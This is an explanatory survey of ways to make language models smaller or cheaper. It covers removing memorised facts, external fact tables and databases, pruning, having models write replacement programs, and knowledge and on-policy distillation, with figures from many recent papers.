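Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorized material from a finished model, OLMo-2 7B. They estimated how much the model's average loss would suffer from a small change to its weights in each of many directions. A direction that most texts use has a large effect on the average. A direction that helps the model recite one passage matters greatly for that passage but hardly affects the average. They removed the low-scoring directions from the MLP layers at three depths and compared the model's scores with its original ones:

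| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In a word problem about three cities with 20, 80 and 160 sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The edit reduced recall of rare facts most. Accuracy fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but barely changed for naming a country's largest city.

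This edit separates recitation from reasoning well, but it separates facts from reasoning much less well, since the model still answered most of the factual questions it had answered before. The edit also raised perplexity on general text from 19 to 23.

The split is clearer when a model is trained from the start with a separate place for facts. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) added a table called Engram to a model from DeepSeek. The latest two or three tokens determine which rows of the table the model reads, and a learned gate controls how much of the rows' content enters the residual stream. With the table switched off, the 27-billion-parameter model kept 81–93% of its scores on reading comprehension but only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests. The model had never trained without the table, so some of the drop may come from the sudden removal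 rather than the loss of stored facts.

Engram improved reasoning as well as recall. It scored 3.4 points higher on the MMLU exam and 5.0 points higher on a set of difficult reasoning tasks than a model of the same size that used the same amount of computation. Cheng and colleagues argue that, with the table, the early layers no longer have to assemble familiar names. In an earlier study they cite, an ordinary model took about six layers to turn "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of the person. A table with 100 billion parameters, kept in the computer's main memory, slowed two smaller models by less than 3%. A person can't read the table, though, because its rows are learned vectors.

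Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, stored facts in a readable database instead. Language models marked facts in Wikipedia and collected 54.6 million entries, such as Napoleon's place of birth. A small model then learned to query the database wherever it needed one of these facts. The training loss excluded the answers, so training did not reward the model for memorizing them.

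The 382-million-parameter model with a database wrote biographies in which 32% of the statements were correct, compared with 14% for the same design without one. Llama2-7B, 18 times larger, scored 34%. The database helped less at completing a sentence with a missing fact. The small model's first token was right 34.6% of the time with the database, 34.5% without it, and 44.4% for Llama2-7B. General language understanding was no worse in tests, but these results are little evidence about harder reasoning.

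Later projects extend the idea. *Search From the Start* (2026) reports that a 400-million-parameter model with web search beat SmolLM3-3B on average at answering questions. SmolLM3-3B had to answer from memory, so the comparison shows how much search can make up for size, not that the smaller model reasons better. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), a small reasoning model can request a missing fact or formula from another model, which isn't given the problem and so can't do the reasoning. All of these systems still need the facts to be stored somewhere, but the small model no longer has to include them in every calculation.

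### Cutting out one skill

Someone who only needs a model to write Python might want to keep that skill and discard the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried this with Llama-3.2-1B in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to predicting Python code, removed the least important neurons and trained the remaining network on more Python.

The extra training quickly repaired most of the damage. But after a moderate amount of it, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed unimportant, so the ranking had not found a distinct group of Python neurons. Starting from the pruned model was still more efficient than training a new small network, with or without a teacher. Michaud and colleagues didn't test whether the pruned models had lost their other skills, so the smaller models may not have been more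 specialized.

Experiments on small networks suggest that skills can be hard to separate. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of tasks that involved determining whether certain groups of bits contained an odd number of 1s. They then removed as many neurons as they could while preserving performance on one family. The remaining network could often still do some tasks from the other. The overlap between skills varied with the random starting weights, and training with a penalty on the number of neurons in use separated the skills better.

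A narrow skill may also be hard to learn without simpler ones. One task combined four groups of four bits, so the network had to check 16 bits at once. When training included the four smaller tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined one, but without them none of the 40 did, even after 2 billion examples. The task is artificial, and Michaud and colleagues point out that developers can train good specialized models in many fields. But where skills build on one another, a program for one skill would have to include the simpler skills it depends on.

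### Many small rules or a compact core?

These results bear on a disagreement about what would remain of a model without its facts. On one view, a model's general ability is the sum of many narrow procedures. The rules Llama3-8B uses for arithmetic and the damage to arithmetic in the edited OLMo model both fit this view. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) cites two further findings. Dziri and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could score well on multi-step problems by matching patterns, but fail when the problems changed. Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" often could not infer "B is A". Both studies tested models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence that such shortcuts exist than that current models depend on them.

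Karpathy takes the opposite view, that a fairly small "cognitive core" could do most of the reasoning. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes his description of "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". In an interview quoted in Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, he suggests that models might even improve with less knowledge. The edited OLMo model partly supports him, because its logical reasoning survived. So does *HRM-Text* (2026), which describes a compact model that does well in mathematics with less factual knowledge than usual. The paper proposes adding an external store of facts but doesn't build one.

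Sean Goedecke gives two reasons to doubt that knowledge can be removed from a model without harming its reasoning. A model may need stored examples of a technique to use it, so removing the examples would remove the skill. Good reasoning may also depend on broad concepts that only large models form. The gains from Engram and external databases don't settle this, because those models still kept everything except simple lookups in their weights.

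The failure to find Python neurons doesn't settle the question either, because a network could contain thousands of separate procedures and still spread each one across most of its neurons. Even if Karpathy is right, the core would be a smaller neural network with its facts stored elsewhere. With 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, it would take up 6 gigabytes, and someone would still have to extract the procedures from it to turn any of it into ordinary code.

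## Can a language model write the program that replaces it?

In program distillation, a model writes a program that then does a task without the model. This works even with commercial models whose weights are secret. The program replaces the whole model on one task, whereas Hayes and colleagues had Claude write programs for single attention heads.

Two papers tested early versions of this idea in 2023. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote and tested a Python function from a few examples of a task, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the function on new cases. *Language Models Enable Simple Systems for Generating Structured Views* compared having a model extract data from every document with having it read a few and write code to process the rest. Using code cost less but lowered the quality of the results. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve used a similar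 cycle of writing and testing programs to look for new mathematical results and better algorithms.

### The loop

Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, tried this on 27 control tasks from Gym, a standard collection of simulated games and robots. In one task, CartPole, a pole stands on a cart, and the program has to keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right up to 500 times. The loop works as follows:

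1. The model receives a simple starting program and a description of the task, including what the program can observe and how the simulator scores it.
2. It writes a new version, using what it already knows about such tasks.
3. Software runs the new version in the simulator under a fixed set of starting conditions and calculates the average score.
4. If the new version beats the best one so far, it takes its place.
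5. The model studies the results and tries again. Separate software prompts it if it gets stuck or stops too early.
6. At the end, the software freezes the best program and scores it under new starting conditions.

The programs can't import libraries, open files or load trained weights. For CartPole, a program could be as short as this invented one:

```
def act(position, speed, angle, spin):
    return RIGHT if angle + 0.3 * spin > 0 else LEFT
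```

The program pushes the cart toward the side where the pole is leaning or falling. Changing 0.3 to 0.5 would adjust a parameter, while adding a term that keeps the cart near the middle would change the program's structure. Each kind of change improved the program in about a third of attempts, but the median successful structural change contributed 9.3% of a run's total gain, compared with 1.4% for a parameter change. On average, the first improvement brought 69% of the gain, so a good idea usually mattered more than tuning.

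### How good were the programs?

Zheng and colleagues rescaled the score on each task to run from 0 to 1. For CartPole, 0 means that the pole fell at once and 1 means that it stayed up for all 500 steps. They compared programs from ten language models with several reinforcement-learning methods, which train a small neural network by trial and error. The best of these was PPO (proximal policy optimization). The table includes four of the ten models:

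| Method | All 27 tasks | 11 tasks with a choice of fixed actions | 16 tasks with continuous actions | Hours to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs by Claude Opus 5 | 0.728 | 0.864 | 0.633 | 23.0 |
| Programs by GLM-5.3 | 0.718 | 0.864 | 0.618 | 38.0 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Sol | 0.655 | 0.846 | 0.524 | 16.6 |
| Programs by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.443 | 0.588 | 0.343 | 11.8 |
| PPO | 0.656 | 0.733 | 0.603 | 5.1 |

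The starting programs averaged 0.204, so every model improved on them, but only five of the ten models beat PPO. The best programs had a clear lead on tasks with a choice of fixed actions, such as pushing left or right, but a lead of only 0.03 on tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the force in each joint of a walking robot. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) found a similar limit. Their model-written programs often matched or beat reinforcement learning with far fewer trials, but did worse in MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose tasks require fine continuous control.

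PPO might also have done better with more effort. Zheng and colleagues trained it once per task, for at most a million steps. When they ran GLM-5.3 five times and kept the best program for each task, program distillation's score rose from 0.718 to 0.746, but building the programs took 400 hours.

The finished programs that Claude Opus 5 wrote ran all the tests in 96 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the PPO networks took 147 seconds on a graphics card. The difference is small because the PPO networks are tiny too. The saving is large compared with a language model that makes every decision itself.

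### What did the teacher pass on?

Zheng and colleagues describe the language model as a teacher and the program as its student. But their main results don't include scores for a language model doing the 27 tasks directly, so we can't tell how much of the teacher's ability the programs kept, or whether they surpassed it.

The only direct test was a single round of CartPole, in which GLM-5.3 chose every push itself. It got the full score but took 9.4 hours and wrote 3.3 million tokens, or about 6,700 per push. It wrote 4.1 million tokens while building the programs for all 27 tasks, though it also read 385 million.

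Another experiment gives some evidence that the teacher's knowledge matters. GLM-5.3 ran the tests and managed the revisions throughout, while a different model proposed the programs:

| Model proposing the programs | Score with GLM-5.3 managing | Score when working alone |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.718 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.705 | 0.686 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.646 | 0.443 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.642 | 0.582 |

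The two stronger models proposed better programs. But Qwen's score rose by 0.2 when GLM-5.3 handled testing and selection, so those steps matter too. The software that connects a model to its tools can matter even more. When GLM-5.3 proposed, tested and selected the programs, the score ranged from 0.466 to 0.722 depending on this software.

The experiment shows that a better model helps to produce a better program, but nobody compared the program's moves with the model's, so we don't know how closely the two match. The program may also choose its moves in a completely different way. GLM-5.3 wrote thousands of words before each push, while a CartPole program may only need to add two numbers. The model learned from the simulator's feedback as it worked, so the program may use things the model didn't know at the start.

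### When does it pay?

Writing a program costs money once, and each use then saves the price of a model call. The number of uses needed to recover the cost is:

cost of writing the program ÷ (cost per use with the model − cost per use with the program)

Suppose a company pays one cent each time a model sorts a customer's email. If a program costs $20 to write and test and almost nothing to run, it pays for itself after 2,000 emails. If the program has to pass a fifth of the emails back to the model, it saves 0.8 cents per email and pays for itself after 2,500. If the company also has to rewrite the program every month, it must receive 2,500 emails a month to cover the cost.

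García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, measured these costs for three everyday tasks in simulated phone apps. They recorded an agent, a language model that works step by step with other software, as it handled requests such as "Move my wake-up phone alarm 40 minutes earlier and disable the rest". The same model then turned 14 to 17 recordings of each task into a program. Where necessary, the program uses a small model to choose from a fixed list of options, such as "earlier" or "later".

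| Task | Cost to build | Agent, per use | Program, per use | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow popular artists in a genre | $0.110 | $0.002247 | $0.000023 | 50 |
| Move one alarm and disable the rest | $0.063 | $0.001573 | $0.000034 | 41 |
| Remove songs by release date | $0.126 | $0.004111 | $0 | 31 |

The programs completed all 30 test cases and the agent completed 29. A typical case took the programs 0.6 seconds and the agent 46 seconds. The test cases had new users and data, but every request had already appeared in a recording, so the test doesn't show how the programs would handle new wording. When built from only one recording, the alarm program completed four of ten cases and the song program two of ten. A single recording can't show which details will vary, so a program built from one that contains only "before 2021" may not handle "after 2018".

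The break-even point varies widely between tasks. For collecting data from websites, *SCRIBES* (2025) reports that a script is more efficient once a site has at least four similar pages. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used 9,600 tokens to write code that turns simple requests into function calls. A direct model call used 552 tokens, so the code saved tokens overall after about 17 uses. The code completed 96% of the tasks.

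Whether the program saves money also depends on which model it replaces. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, spent $7.21 on programs that decide which of two answers is better. They estimate that judging 20,000 pairs with GPT-4 would have cost $364, or 1.8 cents per pair, so the programs would break even after about 400 pairs. If the model cost a hundredth as much per pair, the programs would break even after about 40,000.

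### A program can pass the test and still be wrong

Office work often suits this route because it has clear inputs and checkable results. *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) tested 120 data-analysis tasks, such as plotting the number of engaged users if it had fallen by more than 10% since a given date. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, got 89% right as an agent and 97% with written instructions for each type of task. Programs that called the same model only at a few fixed points got every task right. They used 321 input tokens per task, compared with about 23,000 for the agent with instructions.

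Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger model, wrote both the programs and the instructions, but Haiku had to carry out the instructions. An agent running on Opus might have made fewer mistakes, at a higher price.

In one recorded run, the agent was asked to compare the percentage growth of several figures but compared their totals instead. Both methods happened to give the same answer, so the automatic grader accepted the run. The written instructions repeated the mistake, and accuracy on that type of task fell from 87% without instructions to 67% with them. Opus noticed the mistake when it planned the program, but a less careful writer could have turned it into code that gave wrong answers every time.

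### Text is harder

Code can extract data from text when the layout is regular. The scripts in *Co-Scraper* (2026) scored about 95–96 out of 100 on two sets of web pages, on a measure that counts both wrong and missing items. Trooskens and colleagues worked with a much harder source, 5,680 scanned invoices from hundreds of companies. Code that only matched text patterns got 20% of the key fields right, while a model that read each invoice got 80%.

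They also tried code that controlled the process but called the model to read the fields. This matched the model's 80%, with a median time of 2.7 seconds per invoice instead of 6.3. But about a tenth of the invoices needed slow retries, which raised the average to 10.3 seconds.

Pattern matching fails when a writer uses words that the program's patterns don't cover. *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (2025) gives the example of code that finds firearms in documents by searching for words such as "gun", "pistol" and "rifle". The code would miss a report that mentions only a Glock.

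In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by a language model as graders of search results. For each search topic, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three programs, typically about 70 lines of word lists and text patterns. All three graded every document, and the document's final grade was the average of their grades, rounded down. Writing the programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, so using them was cheaper than having Claude Sonnet 5.5 do the grading once a topic had more than about 200 to 350 documents.

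Both methods were compared with human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. On four collections of short passages, the programs did about as well as Sonnet, with scores of 0.48 to 0.65. On research articles about Covid-19, the programs scored 0.51 and Sonnet scored 0.68. When a weaker open model wrote the programs, agreement on the passages fell significantly.

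One topic was "what is cold bridging", which is about heat escaping through gaps in a building's insulation. A relevant passage described anything in the wall that isn't insulation "as a bridge" for heat and cold. All the programs searched for "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge", so they gave the passage the lowest grade. Sonnet gave it the same grade as the human did.

A longer word list would fix this passage but not the next unexpected phrase. Conversations and essays also have no simple score like CartPole's, so the loop has nothing reliable to optimize.

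### Sending hard cases back to the model

A program can leave some cases to a language model if it can recognize the ones it can't handle. This is easy when software can check the answer. In *ReaComp* (2026), a program first tries to find a rule that fits a set of examples. If the rule reproduces every example, the software accepts it without using a language model. Otherwise, a model takes over.

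Judging answers has no such check, so Huang, Qiu and Sala's system passed a case to a language model when its programs were uncertain or disagreed. The programs alone chose the better of two answers 78% of the time, compared with 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 50% for guessing. Adding OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, raised accuracy to 82%, and the combination ran about twice as fast as the model alone. With most small models, accuracy was highest when the model handled 32–42% of the cases.

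Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the programs share. In the cold-bridging example, every program looked for similar phrases, so they would probably have agreed on the wrong grade and never called the model.

In *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), Malik, a Microsoft engineer, describes a hybrid system that handles tens of thousands of network faults a month. An agent investigates each new type of fault. After at least ten successful runs, the system can turn the agent's procedure into code that calls a model for some steps. After 50 more runs and a human review of the code, it can remove the model entirely. Within eight months, 45% of runs used no model, and the cost per fault had fallen by more than 70%. This wasn't a controlled comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the saving.

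A firmware update changed the format of a command's output, so a program could no longer read it. The system went back to the version that used a model, then removed the model again after a series of successful runs. The system could respond because the program had visibly failed. If the update had kept the format but changed a unit from seconds to milliseconds, the program might have kept running with the wrong numbers.

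## How does distillation into a smaller transformer work?

Unlike replacing a model with a program, knowledge distillation isn't limited to tasks that someone can specify and test, because the student can learn from anything the teacher outputs, including conversations and essays.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and usual form. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next, while distillation also uses the probability that the larger model, called the teacher, gives to every other token.

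### What the wrong answers teach

Take the text "Beats Music is owned by" and just three possible next tokens. The teacher gives them scores of 4, 2 and 0. Hinton and colleagues raise the softmax temperature, the number that divides the scores, to make the probabilities less extreme:

| Next token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Sony | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
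| Tuesday | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the combined probability of the two wrong answers from 13% to 33%. The wrong answers therefore have more effect on training, and the student gets a clearer signal that "Sony" is a more sensible mistake than "Tuesday".

Suppose the student's scores are 3 for "Apple", 0 for "Sony" and 2 for "Tuesday". At temperature 2, its probabilities are 0.55, 0.12 and 0.33. To match the teacher, training has to raise "Apple" and "Sony" and lower "Tuesday". Training on the right answer alone would raise "Apple" but lower both "Sony" and "Tuesday".

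The full loss has two parts, where T is the temperature and a is a weight between 0 and 1:

loss = a × T² × (mismatch with the teacher at temperature T) + (1 − a) × (ordinary loss on the correct token)

The mismatch is the sum of −P × log Q over all tokens, where P is the teacher's softened probability and Q is the student's. It differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, so reducing one reduces the other. The factor T² compensates for higher temperatures, which shrink the corrections to the student by a factor of about T². Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the second part. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

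"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors.

In another experiment, the researchers removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after they raised a single number that had been making it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

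### Training on the teacher's text

Many companies sell access to a model's text but not to its probabilities. A student can still learn from the text. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), Kim and Rush applied the basic procedure to machine translation. They trained a teacher, had it translate the training sentences, and trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. The student needs only the ordinary loss, because each token of the teacher's text is treated as the correct answer.

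A single text contains less information than the probabilities, since it shows "Apple" but not how probable "Sony" was. Large amounts of text recover some of the missing information. If the teacher completes the sentence 100 times by sampling, "Sony" should appear about 12 times. Kim and Rush instead searched for the most probable translation, which leaves out such alternatives.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made strong small models this way by training them on the written reasoning of its R1 model, according to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026).

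The weakness of both methods is that the student trains on text it didn't write. When it later answers a question, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. If it has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious mistake at each token, it has about a 10% chance of making at least one in 100 tokens and a 63% chance in 1,000. After a mistake, the text may look unlike anything in its training, which makes further mistakes more likely. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the answer's length, because a longer answer has more places where a mistake can occur and more text after it that the mistake can affect.

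### Two ways to measure a mismatch

A small student often can't match its teacher exactly, so the choice of loss determines which errors it makes. Suppose the teacher starts a certain kind of proof with algebra or geometry equally often and almost never starts with a guess. The student has room for only one of two approximations:

| | Algebra | Guess | Geometry | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
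| Teacher | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | – | – |
| Student that spreads out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Student that picks one | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL divergence, which training with Hinton's loss minimizes, weights each option by the teacher's probability. It is lower for the first student, because the second almost never uses geometry. Reverse KL swaps the two models, so it weights each option by the student's probability and is lower for the second student, because the first guesses a third of the time.

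A student usually solves problems better with one reliable method than with a mixture that includes guessing. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) found that reverse KL consistently gave higher average accuracy than forward KL. But it also made the student's answers less varied, which can hurt later reinforcement learning, where the student has to discover better answers by trying different ones. In one case, a student trained with reverse KL fell from about 45% to 36% on a mathematics test during reinforcement learning, while one trained with forward KL rose from about 40% to 45%.

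### Correcting the student's own mistakes

On-policy distillation changes who writes the training text:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates how probable each token was, given the question and the tokens before it.
3. Each token gets a reward, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.
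5. The updated student writes new answers.

Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Delta Distillation*, illustrate the scoring with a box that holds 3 red and 2 blue balls. Asked for the total, a model writes that it will multiply the two numbers, and gets 6. With invented probabilities, the rewards might be:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "multiply" | 0.30 | 0.003 | −4.6 |
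| "numbers" | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.1 |
| "6", after "3 × 2 =" | 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.04 |

The penalty falls on "multiply", where the answer went wrong. The 6 gets no penalty because it correctly continues "3 × 2 =". Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer would not identify which token caused the error. Text written by the teacher would probably never contain this mistake, so training on it couldn't teach the student to avoid or recover from it. This is why the method helps most with long answers.

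But the reward compares two models, and either can be wrong. Heo and colleagues also scored a wrong explanation of why a Python program prints 23 instead of 5. Parts of it received positive rewards because both models gave the words low probabilities, and the student's were even lower than the teacher's. The researchers had prepared these answers in advance, and a student would rarely write words to which it gives such low probabilities. Still, they got better results by comparing the teacher with its own earlier version, from before its training in reasoning.

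The student also can't learn from a low reward for "multiply" that it should have written "add". One solution is to compare the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. DeepSeek does this for its V4 model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives more stable training as a reason.

The size of the reward seems to matter little. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, replaced the usual reward with +1 if the teacher's probability was higher than the student's and −1 if it was lower. A student with 4 billion parameters averaged 42.0 on six mathematics tests before training, 65.1 after training with these rewards, and 64.1 after training with the usual ones. Rewarding only the tokens that the teacher strongly favored, fewer than 1.5% of the total, gave 64.5. They suggest that the reward's size matters little because the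 student keeps returning to similar situations, so a correction that goes too far is soon reversed.

Some of the student's improvement may not come from the teacher's knowledge. Song and Zheng describe an experiment by Ding and Zhang, who trained a student only on the 20% of its tokens that it had considered least likely. Giving all of those tokens the same fixed penalty worked about as well as using the teacher's scores. The result applies to one version of the loss, but it means improvement alone doesn't prove the student has learned what the teacher knows.

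### Several teachers, or none

On-policy distillation is now a standard tool at some large laboratories. Song and Zheng report that Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models first on fixed answers and then with on-policy distillation, which took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning. Public software such as Hugging Face's TRL and Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker also supports it, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

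DeepSeek uses the method mainly to combine skills. It trains separate specialist models for different fields (more than ten, according to Song and Zheng), then has one student model write answers and learn from the specialists' probabilities.

The specialists can disagree. Suppose one gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.001. With forward KL, the ideal student gives the answer their average, about 0.25. With reverse KL, it uses their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 0.02 before normalization. A very low probability from one specialist can therefore nearly rule out an answer that another rates as likely.

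Many systems avoid conflicts between teachers by choosing one teacher for each question, but training on mathematics can then make the student worse at programming. Lin and colleagues had every teacher score every token. If all the scores pushed the student in the same direction, the student followed them. Otherwise, it followed the specialist in that field. If the specialist strongly conflicted with another teacher, the token had no effect on training. This method beat the one-teacher approach on their mathematics and programming tests.

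Self-distillation needs no separate teacher. A copy of the student receives extra information, such as a worked solution or the error message from a failed program, and scores the student's original attempt. The student then learns from those scores to do the task without the extra information. This can improve a student when no better teacher is available, but it doesn't make the model smaller.

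It's less clear what the student learns from this. In one study that Song and Zheng discuss, the gains were often largest when the copy was given a solution to an unrelated problem, so the copy can't simply have been passing on the answer. In another study, training on correct attempts shortened the student's reasoning, while training on incorrect attempts could make it both shorter and less accurate. This suggests that self-distillation is better at making good reasoning concise than at repairing bad reasoning.

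### Why a better teacher can teach less

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a stronger student. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) tested two teachers on a student with 1.5 billion parameters. One was a model of the same size that had improved through reinforcement learning, and the other was a larger model with higher test scores. The student improved substantially with the first but learned little from the second. The same happened with a student of 7 billion parameters.

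The same-size teachers' largest corrections to the student tended to come at the start of sentences and at points that determined the student's next step, while the larger teachers' came more often on digits and technical facts. Hong and colleagues explain the difference by how well corrections translate into useful changes to the student's weights. A correction may barely affect the weights, or it may cancel out another that pushes the same weights in the opposite direction.

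A second kind of failure compounds from one training round to the next. Each correction also changes the student's predictions in places that weren't corrected. If the student starts producing text that it can't continue sensibly, the teacher has to score that text in the next round, and those scores may be of little use. Song and Zheng note that reverse KL can keep falling while the student learns to write repetitive or meaningless answers.

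Training the student on the teacher's text first can prevent this. Hong and colleagues found that this preparation barely improved a student's accuracy at first, but that on-policy distillation then improved it substantially. Without the preparation, on-policy distillation sometimes made the student worse. Alibaba's two stages for Qwen3 follow the same order.

Long answers remain difficult because even a good teacher becomes less reliable as a student's faulty reasoning gets longer. *Flash-OPD* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the tokens to which the teacher and student assigned the highest probability at each position. By default, it stopped an answer after about 200 positions where fewer than 70% of these tokens matched. This made training 2.2 to 7.5 times faster, usually with no loss of accuracy.

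Facts are another weak point. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which on-policy distillation with reverse KL taught students to combine known steps in new ways but was much less effective at teaching them facts they didn't already have. The teacher scores only what the student writes, so it can't reward a fact the student never writes. Forward KL worked better for facts, whether the teacher or the student wrote the text.

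### Where the student comes from

The student can be a new network with random weights, an existing small model, or a cut-down copy of the teacher. A new network can have any shape but has to learn everything from the beginning. An existing model has already learned grammar and many facts.

Pruning, or cutting down the teacher, produces a student that keeps some of what the teacher has learned. DistilGPT-2, for example, started with every other one of the smallest GPT-2's 12 layers. This removed only a third of the 124 million parameters, because the student kept the whole table of token vectors. Its developers then trained it with a mixture of the ordinary loss and the distillation loss. Nvidia also combined pruning with distillation to make Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B from Llama-3.1-8B.

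Pruning damages a model, and distillation may not repair all the damage. ReCal, a method discussed by Song and Zheng, uses the teacher's answers to decide which parts to remove. After distillation, students pruned this way did better on competition mathematics but consistently worse at following instructions.

### Does the student work the same way inside?

None of these losses uses the teacher's internal computations, so the student doesn't have to copy them. DistilGPT-2 is a good test of whether a student does so anyway, because researchers had already identified several circuits in GPT-2.

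*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) examines two of these circuits. The first completes texts such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Anna". GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time. DistilGPT-2 did so only 35.2% of the time, worse than guessing, and the researchers found no sign of the heads that normally copy the name. The second circuit continues sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a number above 43. DistilGPT-2 mostly kept this ability and was 87.3% accurate, compared with 94.0% for GPT-2. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 had a close match in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2.

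Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation moved this second circuit into the smaller network. A simpler explanation is that the student had the head from the start. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the same two models on continuing a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 4. They found three matching pairs of heads and measured how much the models' preference for the right answer fell without each one:

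| Job of the head | In GPT-2 | In DistilGPT-2 | Fall in GPT-2 | Fall in DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the numbers | layer 4, head 4 | layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Move them to the last position | layer 7, head 11 | layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
| Find the next number | layer 9, head 1 | layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

In all three pairs, the two heads have the same number within their layers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found the last pair. Each layer has 12 heads, so the matches are unlikely to be due to chance. The student probably got these heads when its developers copied the layers, and distillation then preserved them. A student that started with random weights might have no such matches.

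The student had also reorganized some of its computation. One of its MLP layers seemed to do the work of two in the teacher, and one of the teacher's heads had no counterpart in the student. The student relied much more heavily on each remaining head than the teacher did, as the table shows. Haskins and Adams found the same tendency in Minitron and in a distilled version of BERT. A small model trained without a teacher might depend just as much on single heads, so the cause could be small size rather than distillation.

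They also propose a score for how similarly two models work inside, with 1 as a perfect match. A high score can be misleading. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 score 0.92 on the task of choosing the right name, although the researchers' own figures imply that DistilGPT-2 prefers the wrong name on average. So a program extracted from a student can't replace one extracted from its teacher, even if the two models have a high similarity score.

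When the student is already a trained model, distillation tends to build on its existing mechanisms. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that about two-thirds of the attention heads in a base model's circuit were still active after distillation, and that a substantial number of new heads had become active.

To transfer a chosen mechanism, researchers have to add a term for it to the loss. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) did this with small Llama 3 models on questions about which box holds an object. They removed attention heads one at a time from the 8-billion-parameter teacher and from the student, then paired teacher heads with student heads whose removal had similar effects. They trained the student both to answer correctly and to make its heads respond like their partners in the teacher. They scored this similarity from 0 to 1, based on whether prompts that produce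 similar responses in one head also do so in the other.

In a student with 1 billion parameters, training on the teacher's answers alone raised the similarity only from 0.37 to 0.41, while the added loss raised it to 0.71. The heads also became better at attending to the right object. In a student with 3 billion parameters, training the same heads on answers alone gave 77% accuracy, and including the added loss gave 82%. The teacher scored 85%. Pairing the heads at random reduced the student's accuracy to 63%, so the gain depended on pairing the right heads.

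This requires access to the teacher's internal vectors, a circuit that researchers have already found, and a student that can already partly do the task. Wadhwa and colleagues still recommend ordinary distillation for making a generally capable small model. Pairing heads is harder when the two models were trained separately, because their heads specialize in different ways. *KDFP* (2026) leaves attention heads out of its method for this reason.

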